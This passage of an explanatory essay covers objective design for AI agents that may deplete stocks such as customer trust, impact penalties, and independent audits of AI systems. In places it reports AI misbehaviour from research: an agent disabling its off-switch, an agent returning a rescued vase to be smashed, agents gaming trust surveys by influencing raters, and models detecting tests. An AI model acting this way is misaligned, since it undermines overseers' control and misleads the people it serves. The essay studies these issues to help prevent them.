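The best plan under this rule has 15 hasty days and 5 repair days. It closes 250 tickets and leaves trust at exactly 80. The agent uses up all 20 points above the floor because its objective gives them no value, much as a project could run a fish stock down to just above its critical level.

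A common way to train such an agent is to add a term to the reward:

tickets + multiplier × (trust − floor)

The training program raises the multiplier when trust is below the floor and lowers it, though never below zero, when trust is above the floor. In the example, the multiplier settles at 1.5 tickets per point of final trust. A hasty day is then worth 14 − 3 = 11 and a repair day is worth 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent can mix them without losing reward.

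The multiplier is a shadow price, the number of tickets the company gives up for each point it adds to the floor. If the company raises the floor from 80 to 84, the best plan has 14 hasty days and 6 repair days and closes 244 tickets. That is 6 fewer than with the floor at 80, or 1.5 per point of trust. A point may be worth more or less than that to the company. If it is worth 3 tickets, the floor is too low. So a company that sets a floor because it can't put a value on trust can still use the multiplier, by asking whether it would give up that many tickets for another point.

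Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust a penalty in a similar way while the agent is at work. Several weaker overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and the penalty grows as their scores move away from those of a cautious default action. After each step, the weight on the penalty changes by

step size × (loss − target)

With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a harmful outcome (a loss of 1) raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in 20 does harm. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the method only limits how often harm happens, so a stock that never recovers will still run out if it loses a little on 5% of steps. The method also works only if each loss can be observed soon after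 the action, and a loss of trust may take months to show.

A constraint on the average has a related weakness, because the agent can offset a month at 40 with a month at 100. For a critical stock, the limit has to hold at every moment.

Floors are also too rigid for harms that nobody has thought through. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state. It could never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. The agent designed by Saisubramanian and colleagues, as described in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), instead puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as an allowed loss of performance permits. That suits minor damage, but it would leave a critical stock unprotected once saving it required a larger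 loss than allowed.

### Scores in which a surplus can't hide a shortage

A company can also change how it combines tickets and trust. Suppose it scores each as a percentage of a target, and the targets are 10 tickets a day and a trust level of 100. A hasty agent then scores 140 for tickets, and its trust score depends on how long it has been hasty.

| Situation | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lower of the two | Average, each capped at 100 |
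|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, trust at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hasty, trust at 80 | 110 | 106 | 80 | 90 |
| Hasty, trust at 64 | 102 | 95 | 64 | 82 |
| Hasty, trust at 20 | 80 | 53 | 20 | 60 |

The ordinary average treats tickets and trust as perfect substitutes. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) corresponds to an elasticity σ of 1, and taking the lower score corresponds to a σ of zero. The ordinary average favours haste until trust falls below 60, and the geometric mean does so until trust falls to about 71, while the other two rules never favour haste.

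The geometric mean ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum of logarithms. In this and other concave sums, each further point of a stock adds less than the last. A scarce stock therefore counts for more, but gains in other stocks can still make up for a decline in it. Hilliard and colleagues used the geometric mean for the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades chatbots on seven aspects of a good life. According to *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), they did this to stop a strong score in one area from concealing a weak one elsewhere. With seven scores, the effect is small. A model with 100 on six aspects and 50 on the seventh has a geometric mean of 91, compared with an ordinary average of 93.

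If the reward is the lower of the output and stock scores, high output can't make up for a depleted stock, but this can leave the agent with no way to raise its reward. When customer trust is low because the company has just raised its prices, and the agent can't restore that trust, closing more tickets won't raise the reward.

A set point is a target that the agent can overshoot or fall short of. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, each bodily quantity has one, and doubling a deviation more than doubles the penalty, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the target for trust is 100 and the penalty is the square of the gap, losing a point adds 21 to the penalty when trust is at 90 and 81 when it is at 60. Each lost point matters more as trust runs out, although with this penalty the increase is never infinite. Their simulated animal also learned to act before a loss occurred. When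 a cue regularly came before a dose of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the animal learned to start warming itself at the cue. A support agent might similarly learn to warn customers before a planned outage.

Penalising overshoot makes sense for trust, since customers can trust an agent more than it deserves. The company would have to adjust the set point as the agent's accuracy changed. BioBlue found that language models sometimes start maximising even when their instructions call for balance, so a well-designed score may not be enough.

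Satisficing means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any one goal to the extreme. The capped average in the table is a simple version, because tickets beyond the target earn nothing. But when the agent can't reach every threshold, it needs a rule for choosing between shortfalls, and the capped average lets more of one quantity make up for a shortfall in the other. Five tickets with full trust scores 75, the same as ten tickets with trust at 50. An agent that maximises its chance of meeting every threshold might also take extreme measures to be certain it has met them.

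### Penalising side effects on stocks nobody named

All of these designs need someone to name the stock. An impact penalty is meant to avoid this by penalizing the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the current state is from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

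Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many other states the agent has made harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

Reachability is 1 for a state the agent is already in, lower for one that takes many steps to reach, and 0 for one it can no longer reach. In one test, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner is quicker, but the agent can't get it out again, so every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable. With the penalty, the agent takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box aside instead.

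Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

reward − λ × (sum of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|) / (sum of Q(doing nothing))

Q is the most reward the agent could still collect on one of the extra goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and pushing the box into the corner cuts the second from 8 to 2. With a λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/24, or about 0.17. This is small next to the reward of 1 for finishing the task, but it makes a harmless route better if the delay lowers the reward by less than the penalty.

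Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the idea that an action which ruins many random goals would probably also ruin the one people care about. In five small grid worlds, an AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome every time. Relative reachability failed in two of them. In one, the agent disabled its off-switch. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would pass both tests if it adopted two of AUP's features: comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalising gains in ability as well as losses.

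Computing reachability between every pair of states isn't practical beyond such small worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which the agent can accidentally destroy patterns of green cells. The test used only one extra goal, which the agent derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with an ordinary agent that used the same learning algorithm.

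| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These are good results for a method that never learns what the green cells are for. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. A cruder penalty for any change to the starting layout also led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, although it earned less reward. When Turner and colleagues made λ too large, the agent stopped moving.

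*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) lists problems that later versions of the impact penalty hadn't solved. Doing nothing isn't a safe baseline for an agent driving on a motorway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment stops the agent from smashing a vase it has rescued, but also removes its reason to clean up after itself, for example by closing a door it has opened. In a world where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty still needs some notion of which effects are bad, although it was meant to avoid the need to specify them.

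AUP may also fail to protect customers' trust because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out, it protects the agent's own options. If the support agent can pursue its extra goals just as well when customers distrust it, AUP doesn't penalize it for losing their trust. The method is therefore least reliable for losses that affect people but not the agent.

A penalty for harming a specified party avoids this. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language models could do favours for another team's agent, but some of these favours damaged an absent team's work. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents somewhat less helpful, as they granted 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Telling them afterwards what their changes had broken helped them find safer ways to do a favour without refusing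 it.

Impact penalties are hard to match to one view of substitutability. Their aim, to avoid irreversible losses while people don't yet know what matters, resembles strong sustainability. But the penalty is finite, so a large enough reward can justify any loss. Krakovna and colleagues chose this deliberately so that their agent could still take irreversible actions its task required, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

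### When the stock measure becomes the target

Naming a stock in an agent's objective makes the measure of that stock a target too. If the company measures trust with a survey, the agent can raise the score by deserving more trust or by influencing the people who fill it in. Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that the incentive to influence raters exists whenever an agent's behaviour can affect them. Their argument is theoretical, but Cheng and colleagues' participants did trust the flattering model more.

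The designs differ in how much they reward an agent for a false point of trust. If each point is worth a fixed 3 tickets, every false point earns 3 tickets. With a floor of 80, a false point is worth nothing to an agent well above the floor, but it is worth 1.5 tickets to an agent at the floor, because the agent can then use up a real point. Taking the lower of two scores rewards the agent for faking whichever is lower. A floor therefore gives the agent the least reason to cheat, provided the agent stays well above it.

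One option is to penalise the agent for any change it causes in people's preferences. Ward and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from developing new interests. They prefer path-specific objectives, which calculate the reward as if the agent's choice had no effect on the user's preferences. The agent then gains nothing by changing those preferences or by keeping them fixed. The method needs a good causal model of the user, and Ward and colleagues haven't yet extended it to many time steps. For a stock such as trust, it also has the drawback of removing the agent's reason to preserve the stock along with its reason to manipulate it.

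Another reply is to penalise acts that a computer can verify, instead of rewarding a measure of the stock. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks, rewarding them for finishing and penalising them for breaking rules, such as by changing something before reading it or repeating a request that someone had just refused. On the simpler tasks, the agents almost stopped breaking the rules and still succeeded about as often. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth of their previous level, but the model rarely finished those tasks with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful. For the support agent, the company could penalise closing a ticket without reading the customer's last message. This is harder to fake than a survey score, but it covers only the causes of distrust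 that somebody has thought of.

Frequent updating of the objective can also help, if the company notices the false points before customers leave.

### Proposals that join economics to AI objectives

Several papers from 2026 bring ideas from economics into the goals of AI systems. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI trained to pursue endless growth could treat people as one more resource to use up. They want AI to help keep the world inside Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", the space between a social foundation, below which people's needs go unmet, and an ecological ceiling, above which the economy damages the systems that support life. They also compare caps on resources, such as limits on the energy data centres use, with taxes on environmental damage. A cap guarantees the limit, while a high tax lets a project go ahead if its benefits are large enough. A designer who wants an agent to preserve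 trust has a similar choice between setting a minimum level of trust and penalising each loss of it. But O'Neill and colleagues don't write down an objective, so an engineer would still have to decide how to measure each threshold and what an agent should do when it can't meet them all.

Ruan and colleagues do give a formula:

R = αΠ + βF

In the formula, Π is profit or another output, F is human flourishing, and α and β are weights. F is itself a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. On its own, the formula amounts to weak sustainability, since enough profit can offset a loss of flourishing, and better finances can offset worse relationships. The proposal limits these trade-offs with conditions outside the formula. A company should normally expand an AI project only if total flourishing rises, no important dimension falls below an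 agreed threshold and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under different weights, and the project should do at least as well as the alternatives. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a company's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but the project fails these conditions because workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their jobs.

They also propose a "return on flourishing", which is the change in F divided by the resources spent. If spending is the same every year, the yearly returns add up to (final F − initial F) / yearly spending. This total ignores what happens in between, which is also the problem with rewarding changes in trust. A company could let its workers' wellbeing collapse, restore it by the end and report the same total as one that had kept it steady. Somebody would have to check the thresholds along the way to detect the collapse.

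Ruan and colleagues say they haven't calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and they don't offer the formula as a ready-made reward function. A companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), argues that gains elsewhere can't make up for losses beyond critical thresholds. It deliberately contains no equations, because Ruan wants people to settle whose flourishing counts, which thresholds apply and who may decide before anyone turns the theory into mathematics. That order seems sensible for a whole society. A company with one support agent could start sooner, with a weight on trust, a minimum trust level well above the point at which customers leave, and a way to measure trust that the agent can't influence.

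## Auditing whether the stocks are holding up

A company that includes trust in its support agent's objective still has to check whether trust is holding up. It can't rely on the trust figure in the reward, because the agent has learned to raise that figure. There is no standard way to audit the stocks an AI agent may deplete, but most of the methods already exist in national accounting and long-term experiments.

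### The audit, step by step

Suppose the company wants to audit its support agent over a year.

1. List the stocks that the agent could run down and who holds each one. Asking who holds them brings in people outside the company, whose losses its own accounts would miss.
2. Record an opening balance before launch. A trust score of 70 in December means little if nobody knows what it was in January.
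3. Choose measures that the agent isn't rewarded on. For trust, a survey alone won't do, since flattery can raise reported trust while advice gets worse.
4. Keep a holdout group, in this case customers who still deal with human staff. If trust falls equally in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a price rise. Giving both groups the same service for a while at the end, as Google did, helps to show which effects last.
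5. Sample at random. Complaints come from people angry enough to write, and customers who have given up on the company don't send any. If 5% of a random sample of 400 closed tickets contain bad advice, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%.
6. Publish the change in each stock in its own units, then the overall result under more than one valuation.

The list for the support agent might look like this:

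| Stock | Who holds it | A measure outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Customers | How often they follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
| Skill with hard cases | Support staff | Scores on cases they solve without the agent |
| Accuracy of the help pages | The company | Errors in a random sample of pages |
| Public troubleshooting advice | Anyone who owns the product | Newly solved problems on public forums |

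A holdout group works for the stocks in the first two rows, because individual people hold them. It can't work for public advice, because both groups read the same forums. The auditor would have to compare those forums with forums for similar products, much as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other sites.

The last step matters because the choice of valuation can reverse the verdict, as it did for many countries' genuine savings. In the original ticket example, 20 days of hasty work closed 80 extra tickets and cost 40 points of trust. If trust started at 100, the published result could be:

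| Valuation | Result |
|---|---|
| A point of trust is worth 1 ticket | Gain of 40 tickets |
| A point is worth 2 tickets | No gain or loss |
| A point is worth 3 tickets | Loss of 40 tickets |
| Trust must stay above a floor of 80 | Failed, because trust fell to 60 |

Readers who disagree about the value of trust can still use the same audit.

### How many people it takes

People's trust scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agent, so a small survey can easily miss a real fall. The number needed in each group is

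2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / smallest fall to detect)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the chosen size (80% power). If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point fall takes about 1,570 people in each group.

| Smallest fall to detect | People in each group |
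|---|---|
| 1 point | about 6,280 |
| 2 points | about 1,570 |
| 5 points | about 250 |
| 8 points | about 100 |

Those are completed surveys, so if 40% of customers reply, the company has to invite about 3,900 in each group. The people who don't reply may be the ones whose trust has fallen most.

A company with 200 customers can therefore detect only a fall of about 8 points, by which time much of the damage has happened. If it surveys the same people before and after, it can adjust for each person's starting score. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, this roughly halves the number of people needed, to about 800 per group for a 2-point fall. Small companies that use the same agent could also pool their results, which the agent's developer is well placed to arrange. If holding people out is expensive but surveys are cheap, the holdout group can be smaller than the other group,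 though never below about 785 people for a 2-point fall.

A small audit that finds no significant change in trust may have missed a real decline. Even with 1,570 people per group, the estimate is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so a measured fall of half a point is compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 2 points to a gain of nearly 1. Auditors should publish that range.

Detecting changes in rare harms takes far larger groups. OpenAI reports possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a given week, or about one person in a group of 1,570. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 33,600 people per group, and a 10% rise would take about 2.4 million. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but hardly any other service does. If a smaller company finds no cases among 1,570 people, the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%. For rare, severe harms, it would learn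 more by investigating each reported case than by comparing rates.

### Why the auditor should be separate

Governments are judged on growth and inflation, so they have a reason to want flattering figures. Argentina's government intervened in its statistical office in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation was far below private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. The UN's principles for official statistics guard against this by letting statisticians choose methods on professional grounds. Similarly, the team whose bonus depends on tickets closed shouldn't choose the trust survey or decide when to stop it.

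The UN's standard for environmental accounts, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA), also separates counting a stock from valuing it. Timber accounts record the opening stock, the changes and the closing stock in cubic metres before assigning monetary values. When the UN Statistical Commission adopted the SEEA's ecosystem accounts in 2021, it made the physical accounts an international standard but gave the chapters on valuation a lesser status. Countries could therefore agree on how to measure a forest without first agreeing on its value.

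The SEEA also has a line for reappraisals, which are changes in an estimate due to better information. If a new survey of a forest finds 5% more timber than the old one did, the extra timber doesn't count as growth. An audit of trust needs the same line, or a company could reword its survey and report the higher scores as an improvement.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to requiring such an audit than any of the AI companies' arrangements. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year the companies that run them assess the risks of their own services, and outside auditors examine their safeguards (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Article 34 includes serious harm to people's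 physical and mental wellbeing among those risks, so in principle it covers the slow loss of a stock that users hold.

TikTok's risk report shows how far practice falls short. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines how TikTok deals with videos that are harmless one at a time but may harm people who see many of them, such as videos about sadness or body image. TikTok's main safeguard is to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row. The report rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules. But the safeguard is for videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also counts how many people use its wellbeing tools but doesn't measure whether the tools help them.

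Isola argues that TikTok should instead measure how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of similar videos. That would be an improvement, but it would still measure exposure, which is a flow. To learn whether people's wellbeing is falling, TikTok would have to ask them about it and compare their answers with those of a group whose feed works differently.

In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act on both risk assessment and mitigation. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that such runs of videos can damage mental health, particularly that of minors and vulnerable adults. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that Amnesty International had already documented in two studies how the feed can draw children who watch videos about mental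 health towards depressive and suicidal content. These studies are good evidence of what the feed recommends, but they can't show how much it changes the average user's wellbeing.

An earlier preliminary finding, in February, concerned features such as infinite scroll. TikTok called it "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company could be fined up to 6% of its parent's worldwide turnover, so the Act gives companies a stronger reason to comply than a voluntary promise does.

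Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study these risks, which could supply the independent measurement that TikTok's report lacks. But the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. Researchers can't use such datasets to link what someone watched in March to how that person felt in September. Access has also been slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access duties, and gave the company six more months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

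The Act now covers ChatGPT too, which the Commission added to its list in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026), the Commission listed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services. OpenAI could therefore focus its first risk assessment on search results and write little about people who confide in ChatGPT every evening. A useful assessment would report changes in loneliness, dependence and unaided skill, with a comparison group for each.

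### What the AI companies' outside assessors check

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

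In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how Claude affects its users. An audit of users' trust or skill might need fewer redactions, since its results would reveal little about how to train a model.

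OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned |
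| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They check for dangerous behaviour by models and aren't designed to measure whether ChatGPT's users are becoming lonelier, less skilled or more willing to follow bad advice. The hasty support agent would probably pass all of them, because it doesn't deceive anyone or resist control.

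Transluce's work comes closest, since manipulation is one way to use up people's trust. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests and transcripts, which may be too short to detect that loss. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to show the full effect of extra ads. The pilot's terms are still a useful model for auditing stocks. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

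The main criticism of OpenAI's programme is that the assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). More access would help the assessors find hidden misbehaviour, but it wouldn't help much with slow depletion unless OpenAI also collected data on it.

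In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They will also form internal teams to monitor "model safety" and set minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments mentions users' wellbeing, trust or skills, but the companies could still ask their auditors to check for slow losses in these areas.

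### Tests of chatbots' effects on wellbeing

Most published tests of wellbeing grade the chatbot rather than the person. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, for example, scores only a model's answers. This is cheap and quick, and it can help developers catch bad advice before release. But a model could give a lonely user excellent, high-scoring answers for a year while the user stops calling friends.

The month-long trial by Fang and colleagues measured people, but it had no group without a chatbot and was too small to detect slow losses reliably. With about 327 people each in the text and voice groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. The 2-point fall in trust in the sample-size example is 0.1 standard deviations. Much smaller monthly losses could add up to something serious over several years.

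OpenAI's estimates of distress have the opposite weakness. They draw on a huge number of users, but a single estimate for a typical week can't show whether distress is rising. Outsiders could see that if OpenAI published the same figures every quarter, using the same detector. To learn whether ChatGPT was the cause, OpenAI would also need to give a random group of users a different version, such as one that encourages breaks. This is more realistic than keeping people away from chatbots for a year, since they could use a competitor's chatbot.

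### Cost, privacy, gaming and the choice of stocks

Most of the cost of such an audit comes from withholding the agent from the holdout group. If the agent saves $2 per customer each month, holding out 1,570 customers for a year costs about $38,000. That is a lot for a firm with 5,000 customers but trivial for one with five million. The large AI companies can afford it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

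The source of an auditor's funding may matter more than the amount. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor who depends on one client has a reason to keep that client happy. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund that appoints the auditors, would weaken this incentive.

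Privacy is a stronger objection, because the audit has to connect each person's use of the agent with their later answers. But the auditor can compare trust in the two groups without reading conversations, using only a random identifier, the person's group and the two survey scores. Checking the quality of advice does require someone to read tickets, so the company should ask for consent and remove names first. Asking for consent could bias the results, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

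A company could also game the audit by treating customers better while the auditor is watching. The auditor can prevent some of this by choosing whom to survey only after the year has ended, when it is too late to treat those people differently. Surveying real customers also avoids a problem with simulated tests, in which a model may detect signs that it is being tested. The easiest way left for the company to game the audit is to choose stocks it knows are healthy, so the people who hold the stocks should help choose which ones are audited.

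Customers, unions and regulators won't all agree on which stocks to audit. A customer may care about privacy, a union about staff skills and a regulator about mental health. But if an audit tests ten unrelated stocks at the usual 5% level and none has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Testing each stock at 0.5% brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed from 1,570 to about 2,660 per group. A sensible compromise is to name two or three main stocks before the audit starts, test those strictly, and publish the results for the rest as early warnings to check the following year.
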